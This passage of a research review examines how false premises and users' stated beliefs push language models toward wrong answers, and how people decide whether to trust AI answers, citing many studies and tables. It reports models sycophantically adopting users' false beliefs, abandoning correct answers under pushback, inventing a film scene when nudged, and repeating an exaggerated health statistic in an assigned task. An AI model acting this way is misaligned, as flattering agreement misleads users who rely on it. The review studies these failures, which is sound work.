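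The two studies' results may differ because of how the falsehood is presented. Sathyanathan and colleagues always state the claim outright, even when they demand a report confirming it, so a model that reasons first has an obvious statement to check. When a user asks which country will send troops to France after an election, the question asks only for a country's name, and the model can use all its reasoning to find one. The studies also differ in method, since Sathyanathan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing reasoning models with other models. Berenstein gives no figures for this result, and a lack of statistical difference doesn't rule out a small benefit.

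### Nonsense questions and newer models

BullshitBench v2, a 2026 test published by the model-ranking site Arena, contains 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Three models judge whether each answer clearly rejects the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91% of the questions, Qwen 3.5 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48% each, and GPT-4o-mini 2%. Letting models reason more didn't reliably help, and it made the results worse for several model families. Arena suggests that training in reasoning may teach models to solve whatever problem they receive.

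The spread is too wide to be explained by the judges, which agreed about 80% of the time, although one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also being tested. A more serious problem is that the published method doesn't mention using sensible questions as a control. A model that rejected every question would score 100%, so a high score could reflect good judgement or just a tendency to reject questions.

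*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model already in use on people's devices with 110 false-premise questions and, as controls, 150 answerable ones. The model made up answers to 69.1% of the false-premise questions, while the rates for comparable Gemma and Llama models were about 26% and 13%. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of the answerable questions, so it had plenty of room to be more cautious.

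### Ordinary assumptions

Watson and colleagues found almost no connection between presuppositions and hallucination in GPT-4o's answers. The odds ratio was 1.06, which would raise a query's chance of being risky from 20% to about 21%.

This is compatible with the other results, because most presuppositions are true. "Who wrote *The Road*?" presupposes that somebody wrote it. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), which uses a similar list of features, defines a presupposition as any unstated assumption in the query. If Watson and colleagues counted them the same way, their figure mixes a few false presuppositions with many true ones. If true presuppositions leave the risk at 20%, false ones raise it to 60%, and 2% of presuppositions are false, the average risk is 20.8% and the odds ratio is 1.05, close to what they found.

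The regression may also attribute some of the harm from false premises to answerability, which it includes as a separate feature. A question with a false premise usually has no correct answer, so GPT-4o may have labelled it unanswerable. This is probably a smaller factor, since the simple correlation between presupposition and risk was also close to zero (0.05).

False premises are probably more common in everyday questions than in the test sets Watson and colleagues used. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. The models tested answered the false-premise questions as fluently as the sound ones. Asking a model to check the premise first didn't help much. Qwen2.5-7B's average soundness score was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with a false premise.

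## Users who state a belief or sound certain

Users sometimes state a mistaken view openly rather than building it into a question as an assumption, and models often agree with it. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. A model that agrees with a false belief is hallucinating, and the user has little reason to check an answer that confirms what they already thought.

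Suppose someone asks which ocean contains the Java Trench. The answer is the Indian Ocean, but the user can push the model towards a wrong answer in three ways:

- **Stated belief:** "I think it's the Pacific."
- **Certainty:** "I'm certain it's the Pacific."
- **Pushback:** The model answers "the Indian Ocean", and the user replies, "I don't think that's right."

It helps to keep these apart, because a model that resists one can give in to another.

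### A stated belief

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, took 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese web searches. They put them to Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, each with reasoning on and off. Some prompts added "I think the answer is Yes. What do you think?" or the same with "No". The models could reply only "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". These are the averages over the six combinations of model and reasoning setting:

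| User's stated belief | Right | Wrong | Uncertain | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 20.7% | 24.3% | 27% |
| Right | 61.0% | 20.9% | 18.2% | 26% |
| Wrong | 52.5% | 28.3% | 19.2% | 35% |

The models said "Uncertain" less often when the user stated a belief, whether it was right or wrong. When the belief was right, most of the extra answers were right too. When it was wrong, right answers fell by only 2.5 points on average, but wrong answers rose by 7.6.

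Accuracy alone understates the harm. Liu and colleagues report that wrong beliefs lowered the share of right answers by up to 5.2 points but raised the share of wrong answers by as much as 12 points, for Qwen-Plus with reasoning. Doubao with reasoning answered about 63% of questions correctly with or without the wrong belief, but its wrong answers rose from 21% to 31%.

Reasoning made all three models less likely to change a right answer to "Uncertain" but more likely to change "Uncertain" to the user's wrong answer, which Qwen-Plus did in 56% of such cases. The models answered only 55% of the questions correctly without a hint, so the effect may be smaller on easier questions. The models replied in one word, so they could not explain a disagreement.

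*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured the same tendency in ordinary written replies. The researchers tested 18 models with about 11,000 prompts, ranging from sceptical to convinced, on 349 claims. Other language models read each prompt and each reply separately and estimated how likely the writer seemed to think the claim was. The score is the shift in the belief expressed in the model's replies as a percentage of the shift in the user's belief, with both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true).

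| Model (August 2026) | Conversation | Assigned task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

To illustrate these scores, suppose GLM-5.2 would rate a claim at 50% if the user sounded undecided. If the user goes from sounding 20% sure to 80% sure, the model's rating rises from about 40% to 60% in conversation, and from about 27% to 73% when the user assigns a task.

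All 18 models deferred to users more when they were given a task, even though Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered. In one task, a user asked for a sign that contained an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the statistic, while Claude Fable 5 corrected it in the sign it wrote.

The ranking is more reliable than the scores. Two models wrote the test prompts, and every model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on the prompts by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Fable 5's score of 1 therefore probably averages some deference on one set with some contrariness on the other. Botas and colleagues also warn that a model could score well by being too rigid to change its position or by refusing tasks.

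### How certain the user sounds

In their Phare benchmark, Le Jeune and colleagues presented 17 models with false or controversial claims at three levels of confidence: "Could it be true that…", "Many people seem to agree that…" and "I firmly believe that…". More confident wording made 10 of the models significantly worse at rejecting the claims, with accuracy falling by up to 15%.

The middle wording appeals to other people's opinions, so the three levels differ in more than certainty. The test also included no true claims. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that insistent requests made models agree more with both true and false claims, and the models Phare tested may also have become more likely to agree with any claim.

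A cleaner test comes from De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They gave 56 open-weight models a choice between a right answer and a plausible wrong one, using only questions that each model could answer correctly. They then added a user or another source who favoured the wrong answer:

| Who favours the wrong answer | Model switches to it |
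|---|---|
| User, very unsure | 17% |
| User, at two levels in between | 24%, then 34% |
| User, very sure | 47% |
| A majority of people | 21% |
| A random person | 46% |
| An expert | 55% |

Stating a belief had a large effect even when the user was very unsure, and the effect nearly tripled when the user was certain. Prompts that only described the user, for example as a child or a professor, changed fewer than 1% of answers. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and some were not trained to follow instructions, so these rates are probably higher than those for current commercial chatbots.

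The effect also depends on how the user phrases the belief. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models on questions without a correct answer, such as moral disputes from Reddit and choices between two written responses. It compared how often a model picked an answer when the user leaned towards it and when the user leaned away. In the choice between responses, Llama 4 Scout was about 68 times as likely to pick response A after "Consider that it's certainly A" as after "Consider that it's certainly not A". With "Isn't it certainly A?" and its negative, the difference was only about 5%.

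A ratio of 68 can arise because the model almost never picks A when told that A is wrong, so the two percentages would be more informative than the ratio. But all six models agreed more with commands as the stated certainty rose, which was not true of questions. A model may treat "Consider that it's certainly A" partly as an instruction to answer A, which would fit the higher scores for assigned tasks in the study by Botas and colleagues.

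### Repeated nudges

Agreement can also build up over a conversation. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) describes an audit called HAUNT, which tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on popular films and novels. Each model first wrote true and false statements about a work, then judged which were true. The researchers then nudged the model to accept the false statements.

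This method needs no answer key because it compares the model with itself. The lack of a key is also a limitation, since a statement the model wrote as a lie could happen to be true.

Claude was best at resisting nudges to accept falsehoods, ChatGPT and Grok did moderately well, and Gemini and DeepSeek did worst. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time, according to the Rochester Institute of Technology's announcement *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*. Newer versions were not always more resistant.

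One recurring nudge was "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?", asked about films such as *Good Will Hunting* that have no such scene. Some models then made up a scene that mixed accurate facts about Hitler with the film's characters. A second nudge raised agreement by 28%. Only this increase shows the effect of persistence, because the first nudge is a question with a false premise. RIT doesn't give the starting rate, so it is unclear how many more fabrications there were.

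### What a changed answer means

Most tests of pushback report a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after the user objects. Researchers disagree about how much of the flip rate is due to sycophancy.

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that some apparent sycophancy comes from the model's own uncertainty. They asked seven models each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and called a model certain if it gave the same answer every time. They then had the model choose from four options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and asked whether it would switch.

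| Questions | Switched, all | Switched when certain | Switched when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Guo and colleagues would call only the switches in the third column pure sycophancy. Uncertainty clearly matters, especially in economics, but it doesn't explain most of the switching. Leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the overall rate by only 2 to 3 points.

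The standard follow-up asked the model to "consider" an alternative option and then re-evaluate, without saying that the user preferred it. The model might therefore have switched because it took the option as a hint, rather than out of sycophancy. Models generally switched more when the follow-up attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists, which is better evidence of deference.

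To describe the role of confidence more exactly, De Marez and colleagues define a model's truth margin as the log-odds it gives the right answer over the wrong one before any pressure from the user. The user's statement lowers these log-odds, and the model switches to the wrong answer only if the drop is larger than the margin.

Suppose a user's statement lowers a model's log-odds of giving the right answer by 1.5. A model that starts at 90% has log-odds of 2.2, so it falls to 67% and keeps the right answer. A model that starts at 70% has log-odds of only 0.85, so it falls to 34% and switches.

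Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, cut the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same questions. The gain came from larger margins; there was no reliable difference between tuned and untuned models in how far users could push them relative to each model's usual spread of margins. De Marez and colleagues raise the possibility, which they didn't test, that training a model to be less overconfident could shrink its margins and make it easier to sway.

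Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object to ranking models by flip rates at all. They replayed conversations with eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with and without the line in which the user pushes back. The difference between the two versions isolates the effect of that line. On 240 moral stories, they compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who just questioned the answer:

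| Model | Extra flips, opposite opinion (points) | Extra flips, mild challenge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the two kinds of ranking had a correlation of about zero. For example, GPT-5-mini ranked above Claude Haiku 4.5 on one test and below it on the other.

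The moral stories have no agreed answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70–91% with most kinds of pushback. About 85–94% of the replies with working reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing new working, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Measuring only how often the models changed their answers would treat both behaviours as the same fault.

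Models also change answers when nobody objects, so measuring the effect of pushback requires a comparison without it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek without reasoning abandoned 30.5% of the answers it had previously got right after a user stated a wrong belief. Most of these changes probably had little to do with what the user believed, because the model's overall share of right answers was almost the same when the user was wrong (47.4%) as when the user was right (48.1%).

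### When agreeing is reasonable

A user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model prefers one, and the user prefers the other. If their errors are independent, the odds that the model is right are

p/(1 − p) × (1 − u)/u,

where p is the model's confidence before it hears from the user, and u is how often users like this one are right. The table turns these odds back into percentages:

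| Model's initial confidence | User right 50% of the time | User right 70% of the time | User right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 39% | 14% |
| 80% | 80% | 63% | 31% |
| 95% | 95% | 89% | 68% |

The model should switch when the figure falls below 50%, which happens whenever u is greater than p. A user who is right half the time on such questions shouldn't change the model's confidence, but if the user is right 90% of the time, a model that is 80% sure should switch.

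Certainty can also be evidence. If people who say "I'm certain" are right 90% of the time and people who say "I think" are right 70% of the time, a well-calibrated model should move further towards the first group's answers. In the experiments, researchers assigned the certainty themselves, so it didn't indicate whether the user was right, but a model can't tell this from the prompt. In tests where the user is always wrong, such as those by Guo and colleagues and De Marez and colleagues, every move towards the user's answer counts as an error.

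Even so, users' reliability can't justify everything in these results. A model that is nearly sure of an answer should rarely abandon it for a stranger's opinion, yet the models that Guo and colleagues classed as certain switched in 10% to 29% of cases. Repeating an objection without a new reason also adds little evidence. The best response to disagreement is often to recheck the answer, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, or to ask why the user thinks otherwise.

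How easily a model should yield also depends on who uses it. Guo and colleagues suggest that a tool for physicians should stay open to expert correction, while one for patients should hold its position more firmly. A general chatbot serves both, and it usually can't check whether a user who claims to be a physician is one.

### Telling the model not to agree

The obvious remedy is to instruct the model to ignore the user's opinion. The objection is that this can also block justified corrections, and the results from Liu and colleagues support it. They added an instruction not to go along with the user's view unless it was true, again averaged here over the six settings:

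| User's belief | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | No | 52.5% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| Wrong | Yes | 52.2% | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| Right | No | 61.0% | 20.9% | 18.2% |
| Right | Yes | 55.7% | 19.9% | 24.4% |

When the user was wrong, the instruction replaced some wrong answers with "Uncertain" but on average didn't restore the right ones. Qwen-Plus was the exception, gaining 7.2 points of accuracy with reasoning on. When the user was right, the instruction lowered accuracy in all six settings, on average to roughly its level before the user said anything.

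Whether the instruction is worthwhile depends on how often users are wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the instruction improves the average score only when users are wrong at least about half the time. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, it improves the score once users are wrong about 14% of the time. The instruction therefore makes more sense for medical questions than for trivia.

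The prompt that asked the model to ignore the user also defined when to answer "Uncertain", and the other prompts did not. Some of the extra caution may come from that definition rather than from the request.

A direct instruction against sycophancy can also backfire. Bhalla and Gligorić told models "Do not be sycophantic" and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. The instruction reduced agreement with the user in some models but increased it in Llama 4 Scout, and it made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more likely to disagree. It helped least when the user sounded most certain.

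Results were better when the model worked through five steps, which included considering what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. The user's leaning then had almost no effect on most of the models. Gemma 3 4B was still about 2.3 times as likely to give an answer when a very certain user favoured it as when the user opposed it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence for or against a claim, so the method didn't simply stop it from changing its answers.

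The comparison somewhat favors the five-step version, which included ten worked examples and let the model reason before answering, while the simple instruction required a one-word answer. Some of the benefit may come from reasoning of any kind.

Users can also leave their opinion out of the question. In the study by Liu and colleagues, this would have avoided the extra wrong answers when the user was mistaken, but it would also have lowered accuracy by about 6 points when the user was right. Someone checking a belief they are unsure of would benefit more from this than an expert would.

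### Low standards and commands

Wording can also signal what standard of answer the user expects, without favouring any particular answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, first found trivia questions that three small open-weight models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions again with different introductions. One described a hard test on which Bob needs only 50% to pass and should guess if unsure, and it contained deliberate typing errors. Others demanded complete accuracy. The table shows how often the models now got the questions wrong, averaged over the three models:

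| Introduction | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 4.6% | 8.9% |
| Demand for accuracy | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| Various personas, such as a hesitant user | 4.9% | 11.4% |
| Low standards (Bob's test) | 5.6% | 11.7% |

Models did worse when the user seemed to expect a low standard, but only by 1 to 3 points compared with an ordinary request. De Marez and colleagues found that models changed 17% to 47% of their correct answers when a user favoured a wrong one. The studies used different models and question formats, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the user's belief matters much more than the standard they seem to expect.

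Demanding accuracy didn't help. When asked to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Many of these errors probably have nothing to do with the accuracy the prompts demanded, because the first round gave the models three example questions and the later prompts gave only one, and even trivial changes to a prompt can alter individual answers. The typing errors in Bob's prompt may also have caused the small difference.

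Telling a model to answer without qualifiers can greatly reduce its hedging. *Demands Are All You Need*, a 2026 experiment, put 100 questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions. One invited caveats, one asked the question alone, and one added, "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini rated the hedging in each reply from 0 to 4. On matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work, the average rating fell from 2.38 when the prompt invited caveats to 1.59 with the question alone and 0.43 with the command.

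The command explicitly forbids qualifiers, so the result mainly shows that models follow style instructions. It doesn't show that a forceful tone has the same effect. The paper cites earlier work in which rude prompts lowered answer quality and very polite ones didn't reliably raise it.

The experiment didn't measure accuracy, and most of its factual questions were too easy to need a hedge. Sadi and colleagues found that on harder questions, hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. A user who forbids "maybe" therefore loses a weak but real warning that an answer may be wrong. In *Demands Are All You Need*, Claude Haiku 4.5 restored the warning once. When asked for a straight answer on whether eating meat is ethical, it said no, then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading.

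## How people decide whether to believe an answer

The chance that someone acts on an error, the second factor in the expected-loss formula, depends on the reader, how the answer is written and how hard it is to check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, divide the reader's response into scepticism (noticing that an answer might be wrong), verification (checking it against something else) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A reader can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and still miss the error.

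All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Scepticism may have little visible effect on reliance, even among experts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings about as often after an error (21%) as after a correct rating (17%).

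### Why less trust is not enough

Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and three readers decide which to accept:

| Reader | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Wary | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Discerning | 72 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

A warning could turn the trusting reader into the wary one, who acts on six fewer errors but rejects 24 more right answers. Of the answers the wary reader accepts, 20% are still wrong. The change is an improvement only if acting on an error does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. The discerning reader accepts more answers overall than the wary reader but half as many wrong ones.

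Lower trust doesn't always improve calibration. Suppose a tool gets 80 of 100 answers right. A reader who feels 95% sure of every answer is overconfident by 15 points, but if a warning cuts their confidence to 50%, they become underconfident by 30 points. A reader who feels 80% sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated on average but doesn't know which 20 answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

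### What readers can tell from the text

The probability that a model assigns to its answer helps predict whether the answer is right, but readers get little of this information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the US questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. Each person estimated the chance that the answer was right for 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions.

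The table shows how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one when the researchers paired them at random. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Using the model's own probability | Using readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, their confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 29 points on average. This calibration gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and readers could not know that the questions were unusually hard for the models. The discrimination gap is harder to explain by the choice of questions, since readers and models judged the same answers.

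In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and stated confidence. Readers were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the stated confidence was "sure". They were also more confident when explanations were longer. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, as their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

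*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) offers an explanation for why confident, fluent text misleads people. A person who speaks confidently risks their reputation if they are wrong, so their confidence is some evidence of knowledge. A model trained to write what readers prefer can produce the same style without that risk.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the responses where it did. Both gaps narrowed. But readers who had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves did no better, because they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing which answer was right. Overall, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

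### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured acceptance more directly. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight yes/no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could open any sources in Theta's answers but were asked not to search elsewhere, and nobody told them whether their own answers were right.

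| Theta's answer included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. The differences between rows are more informative. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, 65% of participants wanted to ask one if the response gave only an answer, compared with 28% if it included an explanation.

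The best format depends on how accurate the tool is. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, participants would do better with explanations and sources than with sources alone when Theta was right more than about 57% of the time. At 90% accuracy, adding explanations to sources would lead people to accept about six more right answers and about one more wrong answer per 100 questions. That would be a bad trade if acting on an error did more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

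Providing sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People who opened a source accepted Theta's wrong answers 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to click, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. All the sources in the experiment were real and relevant. Invented or irrelevant links might have made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, especially since most participants didn't open any.

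Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, though they still accepted 69.7% of such answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. In one contradictory case, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so some of the difference in acceptance may come from the questions.

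### Hedges

One experiment in the review by Blanchard and colleagues tested hedges. In September 2023, 404 US crowd workers answered eight yes/no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. All participants could use any other resources they liked. In two of the groups that saw AI answers, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

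| Group | Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | All | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges | Unhedged | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person hedges | Hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | Unhedged | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | Hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI | Reached the same answer alone | 77.9% | 35.3% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, a significant improvement. They lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points and of right answers by about 3. Impersonal hedges lowered acceptance by about 15 and 12 points, so they made people more reluctant in general, and people distinguished less between right and wrong answers. People who saw first-person hedges on some answers were also less likely to accept wrong answers that had no hedge than people who saw no hedges at all. The separate figures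 for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis and are less certain.

The hedges were assigned at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped because they prompted people to check other sources. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of questions with hedged answers, compared with 23% of those with unhedged answers. This also explains why hedges improved people's final answers here but not in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants had no other sources to check. A preliminary experiment with citations supports this explanation. Hedges led more people to check the citations, and they reduced acceptance when a citation didn't match the answer but had little effect when it did.

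The group without AI was the most accurate, at 74.2%. This is little evidence about how people would do with a good chatbot, because the one in the experiment was no more accurate than chance. The group did best because its members searched the internet for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers. Seeing an answer largely stopped people from searching for one. Models seldom hedge their wrong answers, so in ordinary use readers rarely get a cue to search.

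### Expectations before the first answer

People also form a view of a tool before they use it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) controlled for the underlying model while varying how its abilities were described to users, and found that their ratings reflected the description more than the model's performance. The paper also cites earlier work showing that a model's stated accuracy affects trust even after people have seen how accurate it is. A developer's claims can therefore continue to influence users after some contrary experience, though ratings don't show which answers users would act on.

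Other kinds of description can reduce reliance. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who read about an AI's values before writing with it relied on it less. A task like this has no right answer, so it isn't clear that the lower reliance was an improvement. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that messages about what language models are had only "nuanced effects" on reliance.

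Without such a description, people seem to start out fairly trusting. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that users relied heavily on an AI advisor from the first conversations, and relied on it less only when they learned it had been wrong. The researchers had expected trust to grow as the advisor gave good advice. In one of their experiments, AI advisors persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. Some of that gap may exist because the AI advisors argued better, not because people expected more of them.

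### Knowledge and the effort of checking

Knowing the subject often helps readers only slightly in spotting errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions. When a wrong suggestion came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. When it came with a written explanation, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Thinking that you know a subject may not help at all. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who rated their own expertise highly judged the models' answers no better than other participants did.

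Jones and colleagues found that knowledge helped people resist false arguments mainly when they were already confident in their answers. On questions that participants had answered with high confidence, an AI advisor changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. On questions they had answered with little confidence, it was equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, where their own knowledge protects them least.

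How hard an answer is to check also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them was easy compared with doing the task alone. A reader can check the claim about Brazil by dividing one number by another, but an explanation of a drug interaction is hard to check without knowing some pharmacology. Older research on automation, reviewed in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people also skip checks more often when they have a lot to think about. In an experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people researching products with an AI search tool tended to take the first answer, even on hard tasks where the tool was often wrong.

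Making answers easier to check can backfire if the aid replaces the reader's own judgment. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people different aids for checking AI answers: the source document, the most relevant passages from it, or an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, people accepted more answers and detected fewer errors. They trusted the explanation no more than the other aids, but it increased their trust in the AI that wrote the answers.

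Offering alternatives has a similar limit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two leading answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy on questions the model had got right, but not meaningfully on those it had got wrong. Readers who reach the wrong conclusion may also not realize it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people helped by a search system or a model rated their confidence above 0.6 out of 1 on average, even for the claims they misjudged.

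### What users say about meeting hallucinations

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT and similar tools. The online survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used mainly open questions. Of the 187 who used such tools, about two thirds said they had encountered hallucinations. When asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss.

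Many participants said they adjusted their trust to the task. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the information had to be correct. Overall, 38% said they always checked what a model told them, 51% checked some of it, and 11% never did. Ryser and colleagues conclude that people who encounter hallucinations recalibrate their trust instead of abandoning it.

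The survey is good evidence of how people think about checking answers, including why they sometimes don't. It can't show whether their trust is well calibrated, because nobody recorded which answers were right. People also can't report hallucinations they never noticed, which are the ones most likely to cause a loss.

There are other reasons to doubt participants' reports that they check answers. Some said they verified everything but also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. The share who said they always check also looks high compared with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 61% of participants never opened a source, although those participants had little at stake. The survey showed people an example of a hallucination, which seems to have reduced at least two participants' trust and so affected what the survey was measuring. The researchers recruited through their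 university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages probably don't describe users in general.

The survey recommends that people use their intuition to spot hallucinations, especially when they can't check an answer, but the experiments give little support for this. Readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues judged largely by intuition and did only slightly better than chance. Intuition may work better for people judging topics they know well, but few of the survey's participants said they used it to detect errors.

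### Whether experience corrects trust

Jones and colleagues tested what people do after repeated errors. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students either discussed five science and logic questions with an AI advisor or read a one-line hint from it. The advisor argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or on none of them. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer, against a right one that the student had been 95% sure of on average. The table shows how often students who had a conversation gave in:

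| | Advisor had been right four times | Advisor had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Never learned the right answers | 38% | 48% |

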